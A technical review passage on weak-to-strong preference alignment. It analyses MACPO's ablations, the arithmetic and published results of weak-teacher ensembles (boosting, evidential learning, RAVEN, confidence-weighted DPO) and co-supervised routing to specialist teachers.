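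That doesn't necessarily make it bad at choosing, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. But it does limit how far a designer can extend the filter. If the student's own answers were added to the pool as a fourth candidate, they would usually have the lowest perplexity, so the filter would tend to select them and the student would end up training on its own output. The filter works in MACPO partly because the pool excludes the student's answers.

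The three teachers' average rewards were within 0.63 points of one another, so always choosing the best teacher would have improved the training answers very little. Yet the filter added 9 points to the helpful student in the first round. This suggests that most of the gain came from choosing well from prompt to prompt, or from giving the student more consistent answers to imitate.

### The other ablations

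Lyu and colleagues also removed three other parts of the method, one at a time, and plotted the results:

1. When the student trained on its own good answers in place of the teachers', its reward declined from the second round.
2. When the rejected answers came from the weak teachers' negative copies and not from the student's own, performance dropped substantially.
3. When the teachers stayed frozen after their initial training, the student ended lower than in the full method.

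The first result is the best evidence that having a teacher matters in the later rounds. It does not show that three teachers are better than one, because a single teacher would also have provided answers the student had not written.

In the first round, MACPO scored 59.20 on harmlessness, no better than RLCD or the confidence loss. Its score rose to 69.55 in the second round, after the teachers had trained on the student's answers for the first time. Retraining teachers may therefore help more than adding them, although some of the gain may come from the student's second pass through the same prompts. A fair test would vary the number of teachers and the retraining separately.

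The teachers improved so much that all three eventually scored higher than the best rival's student, a model about ten times their size. This might be because mutual training is very effective, because the rivals trained their 70-billion-parameter students badly, or because the reward model gives higher scores to a style that a small model can pick up easily. Human or GPT-4o judgments of the teachers would help to decide between these explanations, but the judges only saw the students' answers.

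### Two students, not one balanced student

The third-round scores of 69.81 for helpfulness and 70.25 for harmlessness belong to different models, because each half of HH-RLHF had its own run. Lyu and colleagues do not report how the helpful student behaved on the harmless prompts, or how the harmless student behaved on the helpful ones. The two scores therefore don't show how well any single model balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, let alone the best trade-off available between them.

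This would have been easy to check, since both test sets already existed and the students only had to answer each other's prompts. There is reason to expect poor results, because Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained on only one of the two kinds of data scored below chance on the other. An assistant trained on one kind may not fail as badly.

In one example from Lyu and colleagues, someone asks for the cruellest thing a person could say to make another feel worthless. The naive student replies with an insult. The MACPO student explains that such language is damaging and recommends kindness, which is clearly the more harmless answer. But the harmlessness scores don't show whether the same student would give a similar lecture to a novelist who needs a line for a villain, or to a teacher preparing a lesson about bullying.

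The PKU-SafeRLHF run comes closest to training for both qualities, because its preferred answers had to win a human comparison and meet a safety standard. In that run, MACPO led the best rival by about 3 points, compared with 11 on the harmless prompts and 16 on the helpful ones. The smaller lead may come from the dataset rather than the difficulty of combining objectives. Still, nothing in the three runs suggests that a single student would keep the large gains seen on separate objectives.

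### What the judges may reward

The same OpenAssistant reward model scored both helpfulness and harmlessness. It gives one overall number, so a "harmlessness score" in the MACPO paper is a general preference score on prompts that invite harm. A polite refusal might score well because it is safe or simply because it is well written, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. The reward model's card lists training data including a tenth of Anthropic's human-feedback data, along with comparisons of summaries and of answers to questions. Two of the three test sets come from the same Anthropic collection, so the reward model may also share the tastes of the crowdworkers whose choices the teachers learned to imitate, though not all of its training data came from that collection.

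Answer length is a second concern. When asked whether Bali is an interesting place to visit, the MACPO student wrote about 115 words, with named temples and local dishes, while none of the six rivals wrote more than 50. Many users would prefer the longer answer, but the prompt that Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-4o for helpfulness asked it to rate "level of detail", so GPT-4o had an explicit reason to favour longer answers. The same prompt also asked it to consider harmlessness, which again blurs the line between helpfulness and harmlessness.

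The instructions to human judges did not mention detail, and people still preferred MACPO by similar margins, so the wording of one prompt is unlikely to explain the whole result. But length can sway people too. Researchers commonly correct for this with a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were no longer than its opponent's. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, a paper on a single-teacher method presented at the same conference, reports this rate, but Lyu and colleagues report neither it nor the average length of the answers. Length might account for part of the improvement from round to round, if the preferred answers grew longer as the teachers and student learned from each other.

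### Newer models and later work

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and the student, Llama 2 70B, is older than two of its three teachers. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as the student, but Meta trained it later and on far more data, so the gap in ability may be smaller than the gap in size. The pattern in MACPO might not hold for a current model whose teachers are much weaker than it is. Modern base models may also start closer to being useful assistants, which would leave less for any of these methods to add.

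Later research has mostly changed the method rather than repeated the experiment. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used newer models. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.2 model guided a student of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the students improved substantially over their starting points on two general benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. This shows that weak guidance can still work for newer models, but each student had only one weak model, so the study didn't test whether a second would help.

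*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) makes the case for several teachers harder to establish, because it strengthens the single-teacher alternative. It builds on a set-up by Tao and Li in which one weak model learns to label preference pairs and the student then trains on its labels with DPO. Training on only the pairs about which the weak model was highly confident gave better results than training on the full set of human annotations. The paper's method therefore weights each pair by the teacher's confidence. MACPO's one-teacher run had no comparable way to discount doubtful answers, so confidence weighting with one teacher might provide some of the benefit that came from adding the second and third.

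*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak models for preference training. In one of its baselines, adapted from earlier work on Bayesian ensembles, the weak models score a set of candidate answers by the log-probability they assign to each. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer in a pair, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. The weak models were all of the same type, so they had equal weight. In MACPO, the teachers write the answers and the student picks one. Comparing the two designs with the same teachers and student would show whether weak models are more useful as writers or as judges. Using teachers of a single type would also help separate the effect of their number from the effect of their diversity.

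## When is a teacher ensemble better than its best member?

A teacher ensemble is a group of weak teachers plus an aggregation rule. MACPO's runs with one to three teachers could not separate the benefit of having more teachers from the benefit of choosing among their answers. A few cases simple enough to calculate show what more teachers can add.

### The arithmetic of a vote

In the earlier example, three independent teachers that were each right 70% of the time reached 78.4% by majority vote. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%). If the three teachers always give the same verdict on half of the pairs, perhaps because they learned the same bad habit from the same data, the vote is right on 70% of those pairs and 78.4% of the rest. The average is 74.2%, which is half the gain over a single teacher.

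Unequal teachers are a bigger problem. If one teacher is right 80% of the time and the other two 60%, a majority vote is right only 74.4% of the time. The two weaker teachers correctly outvote the best one on 7.2% of pairs but wrongly outvote it on 12.8%. A designer with these three teachers should use only the best one.

The standard remedy is to weight each teacher's vote by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. This is the best possible rule when errors are independent and the accuracies are known. An 80% teacher gets a weight of 1.39 and two 60% teachers get 0.41 each, so the two cannot outvote it, and accuracy returns to 80%, the same as the best teacher alone. Two equally good partners improve on an 80% teacher only if each is right more than two thirds of the time. At 70% each, the vote reaches 82.6%. At 60% each, it takes four partners to overrule the best teacher,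 and the five together reach only 80.5%.

An ensemble therefore needs teachers that make different mistakes and are fairly similar in accuracy, or else weights that reflect each teacher's accuracy. These weights are hard to set because measuring accuracy requires correct labels, which are scarce in the cases weak-to-strong training is meant for. The ensemble studies below all used teachers with the same objective and differ mainly in how they tried to meet these conditions.

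### Training teachers to make different mistakes

Bagging and boosting are two long-established ways to get varied models from one dataset. Bagging trains each model on a different random sample of the examples and averages their predictions. Boosting trains the models in sequence, with each focusing on the examples earlier ones got wrong, and gives more accurate models more weight. Sang and colleagues tried both in 2024, using GPT-2 models as teachers on SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. These questions have right and wrong answers, so the experiments did not test harmlessness.

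Boosting was designed for yes-or-no decisions, and a language model makes a much larger choice every time it writes a token. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted the method to text by treating each token of an answer as a separate example:

1. Every answer token in the training set starts with the same weight.
2. A weak model trains on tokens sampled according to those weights.
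3. The tokens that it predicts wrongly gain weight, and a new copy of the weak model trains on a fresh sample.
4. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if a new model does no better than the pretrained model did before any fine-tuning.
5. To answer a new question, all the models predict each token together. The algorithm multiplies each model's probabilities by its voting weight, adds them up and samples from the total.

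The voting weight is a version of the log-odds above. If ε_t is the error rate of the model from round t and ε_pre is the error rate of the pretrained model, the formula in the paper simplifies to

$$\alpha_t=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}-\log\frac{1-\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}}$$

The formula of Agrawal and colleagues weights each model only by how much it improves on the pretrained model. The usual extension of boosting to many classes instead adds log(c − 1) to each weight, where c is the number of classes. For a language model, c is the vocabulary size, at least several thousand tokens, so the added term is above 8. Two models with error rates of 50% and 40% would then have nearly equal weights, about 8.3 and 8.7. If the pretrained model had an error rate of 60%, the formula of Agrawal and colleagues would give them weights of 0.41 and 0.81.

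Agrawal and colleagues trained the teachers on easy questions with correct answers, had the ensemble answer hard questions, and trained the student on those answers. On new questions from the same distribution, the ensemble improved by up to 4% and the student by up to 3.2%. On harder questions from a different dataset, the ensemble improved by up to 6% and the student by up to 2.28%. The student's largest gain on the harder questions was less than half the ensemble's, so an ensemble's own accuracy may be a poor guide to how much the student will improve. The experiments used question answering and did not measure harmlessness.

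Boosting may also work poorly on preference data. It gives more weight to the examples that earlier teachers got wrong, on the assumption that they are difficult. In a dataset with labels as noisy as HH-RLHF's, many of those examples will instead have questionable labels, and the later teachers would spend most of their training on them.

### Estimating how sure the teachers are

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used five teachers that already differed. GPT2-Large, OPT-1.3B, Pythia-1.4B, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama came from different developers and had about a billion parameters each. The first task was SciQ again, recast so that the model sees a question with one answer and decides whether the answer is correct. The teachers' accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%. The student, Qwen-7B, reached 89.8% when trained on correct labels.

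Their method uses evidential deep learning. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class, while an evidential classifier outputs an amount of evidence α_k for each class k. The probability of a class is its share of the total, so evidence of 4 to 1 and of 40 to 10 both mean 80%, but the second expresses far more certainty. For a teacher's label k, the main term of the loss is

$$\log\Big(\sum_{j}\alpha_j\Big)-\log\alpha_k$$

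This is the ordinary classification loss on the 80%, so it alone does not distinguish between the two cases. A second term distinguishes them by penalising evidence for wrong classes. Cui and colleagues compute the loss for every class and every teacher, and weight it by the probability the teacher gave to that class, so a hesitant teacher's influence is split among several classes. They also adapt the confidence term from Burns and colleagues, which reinforces the student's own predictions.

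The table gives the student's accuracy, averaged over three runs. "Plain average" means the student trained on all the teachers' labels, with the losses averaged using preset weights.

| Teachers | Without the confidence term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Best single teacher of the first three | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Three teachers, plain average | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Three teachers, evidential | 81.9% | 85.0% |
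| Best single teacher of all five | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five teachers, plain average | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five teachers, evidential | 83.1% | **86.6%** |

With the confidence term, the plain average of three teachers did worse than the best of them, as in the 80/60/60 case. The evidential method beat the best single teacher by 0.9 points with three teachers, which is within the variation between runs, and by 2.3 points with five. Without the confidence term, five teachers were no better than the best single teacher under either method. The comparison slightly favors the single teacher, because "best" here means the teacher whose student scored highest on the test.

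Cui and colleagues also found that pairs of teachers agreed around 75% of the time, and concluded that their mistakes were different enough to complement one another. But two teachers that are each right 71% of the time and err independently would agree on only 59% of examples. Agreement of 75% means that both are wrong together about twice as often as independence predicts, so the teachers were far from independent even though they came from five different developers. In the terms of the worked example, they share a verdict about four times in ten.

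The second task was slot filling, in which a model reads a request to a home assistant and picks out details such as the name of a restaurant. A student trained by the best single teacher scored 0.702, one trained by five teachers with the evidential method scored 0.721, and one trained on correct labels scored 0.748. Another rule, joint decoding, pooled each teacher's five best answers and had all the teachers score the whole pool to choose one. Its students scored about 0.70 with three teachers but about 0.67 with five, apparently because one poor teacher, TinyLlama, made the chosen answers worse.

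Cui and colleagues then trained the student on preference pairs, which the teachers picked from its own answers by the probability scoring from the last section. Since some pairs would be the wrong way round, they used conservative DPO, which assumes that a small fraction ε of labels is reversed:

$$\text{loss}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)+\varepsilon\,\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

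The average score rose from 0.721 to 0.724, much less than the difference between runs. The teachers had never trained on preferences, and a "preferred" answer in this experiment meant one teachers would have been likely to write. Cui and colleagues did not measure helpfulness or harmlessness.

### Learning the weights while the student trains

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* introduces RAVEN (robust adaptive weighting), which learns how much to trust each teacher while the student trains. The paper is about teachers that learned from one kind of data and have to label another. Teachers that look equally good on familiar data can differ widely on new data, and there are no correct labels to rank them by.

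RAVEN minimises

$$\text{loss}=\text{CE}\Big(f_s(x),\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i f_i(x)\Big),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i=1$$

Here f_i(x) is the set of class probabilities that teacher i gives for example x, f_s(x) is the student's, and M is the number of teachers. CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the student's probabilities match the target. The teachers stay fixed. The student's parameters and the trust weights θ_i both change, in this order:

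1. RAVEN finds the easy examples, meaning those on which every teacher predicts the same label.
2. The student trains on these alone, with equal weights for all teachers, for between 10% and 50% of the training time.
3. Training moves to the full dataset. On each batch the algorithm updates the student and the weights once, then resets any negative weight to almost zero and rescales them to add up to one.

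The easy examples stop an untrained student from reducing the loss simply by favouring whichever teacher happens to agree with its initial predictions.

This finds good teachers because of its loss, Σθ_iC_i, where C_i measures how far teacher i's labels are from the student's current predictions. Lowering the loss moves weight to the teacher that agrees most with the student. That tends to be the teacher nearest the teachers' consensus, since the student has just learned from that consensus. The paper's theory assumes that this teacher is also the best one.

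The assumption is safe for the 80/60/60 trio if the teachers' errors are independent. The majority verdict then matches the 80% teacher on 80% of pairs and each of the others on 76%, so the better teacher gets the most weight. But if the two 60% teachers always agree with each other, they determine the majority verdict. It matches the 80% teacher on only 56% of pairs, and the weaker teachers get more weight unless the student's own knowledge corrects this.

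In most experiments, the three teachers were copies of one model with different random seeds. The paper compares RAVEN with the best single teacher only on images (wildlife photographs, tumour tissue and satellite pictures), where the average accuracy of the students was:

- 49.8% with equal weights
- 51.7% with the best single teacher, which the researchers identified using correct labels
- 52.0% with RAVEN

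The difference of 0.3 points between the last two is far smaller than the variation between runs, and on the wildlife photographs the best single teacher was ahead. RAVEN roughly matched the best teacher without being told which one it was, which is useful to a designer who has no labels, but this is not evidence that the combination beats its best member. RAVEN also more often failed to give the best teacher the top weight when the teachers' accuracies were far apart, which is when the choice matters most.

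On sentiment classification of Amazon reviews with Llama models, a student trained by three equally weighted teachers reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for one teacher, 71.1% for RAVEN and 72.2% for correct labels. In the same experiment, the evidential method of Cui and colleagues produced a student worse than its own teachers. The RAVEN team reimplemented that method, which may be sensitive to tuning, but the result makes the method's success on SciQ look less general. None of these classification tasks involved harmlessness.

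### RAVEN on preference pairs

One RAVEN experiment did measure harmlessness. It trained three Qwen2.5 models, each with half a billion parameters, as reward models on the helpful half of HH-RLHF. These teachers then labeled pairs from the *harmless* half, and a student with 7 billion parameters trained on their labels. GPT-4o compared the student's answers to 1,000 prompts with reference answers and picked the more harmless answer to each. The appendix is unclear about whether the reference answers came from the dataset or from the student before preference training. In a second condition, the teachers were trained on harmlessness from the start.

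| GPT-4o win rate on harmlessness | Teachers trained on helpfulness | Teachers trained on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 61.4% | 61.5% |
| Three teachers, equal weights | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Three teachers, scoring by probability | 61.4% | 62.8% |
| RAVEN | **64.0%** | **63.6%** |
| Student trained on correct labels | 67.0% | 67.0% |

RAVEN had the best result in both conditions. With helpfulness teachers, it led equal weights by 1.3 points, while the sampling error of a single win rate on 1,000 prompts is about 1.5 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that error suggests because both students answered the same prompts, but the lead is still small. The table doesn't include a student trained from the best single teacher.

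Surprisingly, the helpfulness teachers were useful here, although the below-chance results of Bai and colleagues suggest that the teachers' labels should have made the student less harmless. The paper doesn't report how accurate those labels were on the harmless pairs, which would have helped to explain the result. GPT-4o may have rewarded better writing as well as safety. The helpfulness teachers produced a slightly better student than the harmlessness teachers, but the helpfulness condition also had three times as much training data. Because GPT-4o judged only harmlessness, the student might have become safer by becoming less useful.

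Applying RAVEN to preferences also required a new loss, because the ordinary DPO loss has no term through which the trust weights could learn. The RAVEN team's version, DPO-R, replaces the single constant β with two numbers:

$$\text{loss}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta_c A-\beta_r B)\big]$$

A is the log of the factor by which the preferred answer's probability has changed since the start of training, and B is the same quantity for the rejected answer. β_c is the ensemble's probability that the preferred answer really is better, computed from the weighted sum of the teachers' scores, and β_r is 1 − β_c.

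If the teachers' confidence in the preferred answer is 50%, both numbers are 0.5 and the formula is ordinary DPO. At 90% confidence, the numbers are 0.9 and 0.1, so training pushes the preferred answer up nine times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The loss therefore discourages a bad answer less as the teachers' confidence that it is bad increases. This seems a poor fit for harmlessness, where much of what a student has to learn is what not to write.

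The explanation of why RAVEN finds good teachers also doesn't carry over. The expression inside σ equals β_c(A + B) − B, so the loss favours more confident teachers whenever A + B is positive, whether or not the student agrees with their verdict. Agreement would depend on A − B. RAVEN's lead may therefore come from the altered loss rather than better weights. Running DPO-R with each weight fixed at one third would test this, but the paper's ablations cover only image classification.

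### Why accuracy is the wrong basis for the weights

Log-odds weights, boosting and RAVEN all try to favour the more accurate teacher. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that this can be a mistake when the student predicts a number under squared error and learns linearly, such as a linear layer trained on top of a frozen model. As in the misfit result of Charikar and colleagues, such a student does not learn the part of a teacher's error that it cannot represent. Li and Cai judge a teacher by the error that the student inherits, and extend this criterion to weighted combinations of teachers.

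In an invented example, two teachers make unrelated errors, and the student could learn the truth perfectly from correct labels. Teacher A has a squared error of 10, of which 9 is erratic noise that the student cannot reproduce. Teacher B has a squared error of 4, all of it systematic bias that the student learns easily.

| Weights on A and B | Error of the combined labels | Error of the student |
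|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 1 |
| B only | 4 | 4 |
| Equal weights | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Best for the labels (2/7, 5/7) | **2.86** | 2.12 |
| Best for the student (4/5, 1/5) | 6.56 | **0.80** |

The weights that make the labels most accurate give a student with more than twice the error of one trained on A alone, and do worse than equal weights. The best weights for the student favour the teacher that looks worse, and produce labels with more than twice the error of the most accurate combination. Li and Cai show that the loss from weighting by accuracy can be arbitrarily large relative to the best achievable excess error.

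They also state that adding another teacher helps if its inherited error overlaps with that of the current best combination by less than the combination's own squared error. In the example, B's bias is unrelated to the error the student inherits from A, so adding a little of B helps even though B is the worse teacher for this student.

Li and Cai prove that, in general, a designer cannot find the best weights for the teachers without correct labels. They construct two situations in which the inputs, both teachers' outputs and both resulting students are identical, but the correct labels differ. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation, and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations, because disagreement between teachers reveals how their errors differ but not which errors they share. This limit applies to RAVEN, which uses only the teachers'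 outputs and the student's prior knowledge. For example, if three helpfulness teachers all prefer long answers, their consensus will too.

The missing information is small, however, because choosing weights for m teachers requires at most m − 1 unknown numbers. The expected loss from choosing imperfectly shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of clean labels, and doesn't grow with the size of the student. A practical version would train one student per teacher and compare the *students* on a small set of trusted labels. For a large model, training several students may cost far more than the labels.

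All of Li and Cai's experiments are synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often errors are structured in practice. Their proofs do not cover DPO or fine-tuning a whole language model, except where the model behaves approximately linearly.

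Other studies give mixed evidence on whether more accurate teachers produce more accurate students. In the slot-filling experiment of Cui and colleagues, without the confidence term, TinyLlama was the second-best teacher (0.676) and BLOOM the worst (0.651), but TinyLlama's student scored 0.667 and BLOOM's scored 0.690. With three runs each, these rankings are rough. On the image tasks in the RAVEN paper, more accurate teachers did tend to produce more accurate students. Those teachers differed much more in accuracy, so accuracy may be useful for identifying a bad teacher but a poor way to choose among similar ones.

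### The single teacher that an ensemble has to beat

An ensemble's vote indicates how uncertain its judgment is, since a three-to-two split is less convincing than a unanimous vote. But a single teacher's confidence can also indicate uncertainty, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* bases its method, confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO), on this.

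The teacher is a very small language model, either OPT with 125 million parameters or Qwen2.5 with half a billion. Its last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single score. It trains on human preferences for 30% of the data, then labels the other 70% by scoring both answers in each pair. The higher score marks the preferred answer. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the weight of the pair in the student's loss is

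$$C=2\big(\sigma(\Delta)-0.5\big)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(Δ) is the teacher's probability p that its label is right, so C is the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong. A pair with p = 0.525 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with p = 0.88 gets 0.76. With DPO as the underlying method, C multiplies the loss for each pair.

Weighting a single teacher's labels by its confidence can compete with a majority vote. Suppose a teacher is right 70% of the time overall, but 85% of the time on half the pairs and 55% on the rest, and its confidence matches its accuracy on each half. The weights are then 0.7 and 0.1, and about 81% of the total weight falls on correct labels. A plain majority vote of three independent teachers, each 70% accurate, is right 78.4% of the time. But the single teacher must be well calibrated. The formula guarantees only that the weight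 C lies between 0 and 1, so an overconfident teacher would give its worst mistakes a high weight.

The next table compares CW-PO, which needed human labels for 30% of the data, with DPO, which used them for all of it. It shows how often a separate reward model scored the student's answer higher after preference training than before, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Student | Data | Human labels for everything | CW-PO |
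|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 69.2% | **72.9%** |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpful | 70.2% | **72.7%** |
| OPT-1.3B | Both | **71.9%** | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 65.7% | **72.0%** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 58.5% | **70.8%** |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 72.7% | **75.2%** |

CW-PO had an advantage when the data had one objective, but the advantage shrank or reversed when helpfulness and harmlessness were mixed. This may be because the OPT teacher predicted 69.1% of human verdicts on the harmless data and 64.2% on the helpful data, but only 63.8% when it had to learn both. These are single runs, and as in the MACPO experiments, "harmless" refers only to the prompts.

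CW-PO's improvement over earlier single-teacher training also comes from both better labels and the weights. Tao and Li labeled the pairs with a generative model, which matched human verdicts only 52% to 57% of the time, while CW-PO's scoring model reached 63% to 69%. Comparing weighting formulas better isolates the effect of the weights. Replacing C with σ(Δ), which never falls below 0.5 and so barely discounts doubtful pairs, lowered the Qwen student's average result from 72.7% to 69.4%. Using the score difference Δ itself, capped at 1, lowered it to 68.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Δ is the log-odds, which is the ideal weight for a vote among independent judges but apparently not for scaling a training example.

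CW-PO's gains also shrank as the student got larger. On the combined data, it beat the Tao and Li method by 7.5 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student and by 3.2 points with a 7-billion-parameter one, but scored 0.8 points lower with a 14-billion-parameter one.

The paper's main comparisons leave out ensembles, even though Myeongho Jeon and Maria Brbić worked on both CW-PO and RAVEN. The two methods could easily be combined, since the average of several teachers' scores also has a margin Δ from which to compute C. If three teachers with this weighting did no better than one, the extra teachers would have been adding little beyond a rough estimate of uncertainty.

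CW-PO gives the least weight to pairs the teachers are unsure about. A small teacher is likely to be unsure about borderline requests, such as the one from the user who wants to get into a locked flat without a key, and these are where a student most needs guidance on balancing help against harm. The student's behaviour on such requests will therefore depend mostly on what it learned from easier pairs, and an accuracy figure would not show this problem.

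## How can each example be assigned to the right specialist teacher?

The ensembles in the last section combined every teacher's answers on every example. That is a poor way to use specialists, because if only one teacher in eight can label spaniels accurately, the other seven can outvote it. A mixture of weak experts instead assigns each example to one teacher, so its success depends on the assignment rule.

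In an ordinary mixture of experts, a routing network learns from correct answers which expert to consult. Weak-to-strong training has no correct answers for the examples that need routing. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) therefore proposes that the student assign each example to a teacher.

### Co-supervised learning step by step

Liu and Alahi arrange the weak teachers in a hierarchy. A generalist at the top covers the whole task. Each level below it has more teachers with narrower specialities, which together also cover the whole task. The teachers stay fixed while the student learns:

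1. The student trains on the generalist's labels, as in standard weak-to-strong training.
2. The student predicts a label for every example, and these predictions stand in for the truth.
3. Every specialist on the next level labels every example. The algorithm assigns each example to the specialist whose output best fits the student's prediction.
4. Consistency checks discard doubtful labels.
5. The student trains on the labels that remain. These come from the assigned specialists and not from the student's own predictions.
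6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat on the next level, with narrower specialists and a better student.

The rule in step 3 is

$$\hat z=\arg\max_{z}\; p(z\mid x)\,p(\hat y\mid x,z)$$

Here x is the example, ŷ is the student's prediction and z ranges over the specialists on that level. The first factor is the probability that x belongs to specialist z's domain, estimated without any label. The second is the probability that specialist z gives to ŷ. A separate domain classifier can supply the first factor. A designer without one can treat all domains as equally likely, so that the assignment depends only on the second factor.

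The checks in step 4 deal with examples that are too hard for every teacher, since assigning them differently wouldn't help. For each specialist, the algorithm trains a local student on that specialist's domain. It keeps a label only if the label agrees with the local student's prediction and the local student agrees with the student that covers all the domains. In the experiments, "agreement" meant a match within the top three classes, so the checks removed only the most suspicious labels.

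### The image experiments

Liu and Alahi tested the method only on image recognition. The teachers used AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the student used DINOv2, a much stronger vision model. The researchers froze both networks and trained only a one-layer classifier on top of each.

The first dataset was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The three levels divided these equally among two, four and eight specialists. The student trained on 40,000 images and was tested on another 10,000. When an oracle picked the correct specialist for each image, each doubling of the number of specialists raised the accuracy of the teachers' labels by more than five points. When the student picked the specialist, the gain was about two thirds as large. With eight specialists and the consistency checks, the student beat the generalist's student by more than 15% in performance gap recovered.

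The second dataset, DomainNet, shows the same kinds of object in six styles. The first level had two specialists, one for clip art, quick drawings and sketches and the other for infographics, paintings and photographs. The second level had one specialist for each style. The student taught by all six beat the generalist's student by 17% in performance gap recovered when teachers named a single class, and by 14% when they gave a score for every class.

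DomainNet is a better guide to preference data than ImageNet. On ImageNet, each specialist can name only the 125 classes it has seen, so picking the right specialist rules out 875 wrong answers. Part of the oracle's gain therefore comes from information about the answer, not from expertise. On DomainNet, each specialist covers a style, and knowing a picture's style doesn't reveal what is in it.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the RAVEN team tested an adapted version of co-supervised learning. On ImageNet, the method reached 68.6% with seven specialists, compared with 66.8% for a single teacher and 68.3% for a single teacher with the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues. In seven comparisons on text, it clearly beat a plain single teacher only once, on Amazon reviews with Llama models (70.0% against 68.6%). In the others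 it was level or behind, and on medical exam questions with a 70-billion-parameter student it scored 25.2% against 27.6%. The team's description of the adaptation includes the assignment rule but not the consistency checks, which may explain some of the shortfall. They left the method out of their preference experiments because they considered it unsuited to the task.

### Can the student choose its own teacher?

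The assignment rule is circular because the student's prediction selects the teacher that is supposed to correct that prediction. MACPO's perplexity filter, which keeps the answer to which the student assigns the highest probability, has the same weakness.

Liu and Alahi reply that the assigned teacher's label need not match the student's prediction. The prediction may be close enough to identify the right domain even when the exact answer is wrong. Suppose the student labels an English springer spaniel as a Welsh one. The picture goes to the dog specialist, because the other specialists give almost no probability to any spaniel, and the dog specialist may well correct the breed. If the student had labeled the dog as a cushion, the picture would have gone to the furniture specialist and the correction would have been lost.

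This works well for a task with hundreds of classes, but a preference pair has only two possible labels. If each specialist outputs only which answer is better and all domains count as equally likely, the rule picks a specialist that agrees with the student if there is one, so the student's choice changes only if every specialist disagrees. With two specialists, this is a majority vote among them and the student.

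Such a vote can still be useful. Suppose the student is right on 75% of pairs, the in-domain specialist on 85% and the out-of-domain specialist on 55%. If their errors are independent, the vote is right 81.6% of the time. But if the out-of-domain specialist is wrong whenever the student is, perhaps because both favor detailed, compliant answers, the vote never corrects the student's mistakes. Its accuracy then drops to 72%, below the student's own 75%.

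The first factor in the rule, the domain probability, can prevent a specialist from confirming the student's mistake. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat without a key, and the student wrongly prefers the answer that explains lock-picking. The helpfulness specialist assigns that preference a probability of 0.9, and the harmlessness specialist assigns it 0.2. If the two domains are equally probable, the helpfulness specialist gets the pair and confirms the mistake. If a prompt classifier gives the harmlessness domain a probability of 0.9, the products are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the helpfulness specialist and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the harmlessness specialist, so the harmlessness specialist gets the pair and corrects the student.

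Co-supervised learning would need something other than agreement with the student to identify the domain of a preference pair. The consistency checks would also need a new threshold, because a pair has only two possible labels and both are always among the top three. A stricter threshold would discard the pairs on which student and teacher disagree most, including those where the student most needs correcting. The generalist also has to give the student a reasonable start on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which was difficult for small models in the experiments of Bai and colleagues.

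Repeating the alternation doesn't remove the circularity. Li and Cai's impossibility result holds even for a procedure that trains any number of candidate students and adapts its mixture of labels along the way. There are two situations that no such procedure can tell apart, and in one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improves on its teacher. Their theory covers a single set of weights for the whole dataset, not a choice of teacher for each example, but it suggests that co-supervised learning relies on the student's pretraining to point towards the truth. That assumption is reasonable for recognising spaniels but much weaker for balancing help and safety, because web text is a poor record of what a developer wants an assistant to refuse.

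### What a wrong assignment costs

The simplest alternative is a router that reads the prompt and sends risky requests to a harmlessness specialist and ordinary ones to a helpfulness specialist. Suppose each specialist is right on 85% of pairs in its own domain and 55% outside it. If the router picks the right specialist with probability r, and its mistakes are unrelated to the specialists' mistakes, the accuracy of the labels is

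$$0.85\,r+0.55\,(1-r)=0.55+0.30\,r$$

Choosing between the specialists by coin flip gives 70% accuracy, and a router that picks the right specialist 90% of the time gives 82%. A general teacher that is right 75% of the time does better than routing unless the router picks the right specialist more than two thirds of the time.

The average r can be high even when the router fails on one type of prompt. If a tenth of the prompts are risky and the router sends everything to the helpfulness specialist, r is 0.9 and overall accuracy is 82%, but accuracy on the risky prompts is 55%, barely better than chance. The designer has to check that r exceeds two thirds for each type separately.

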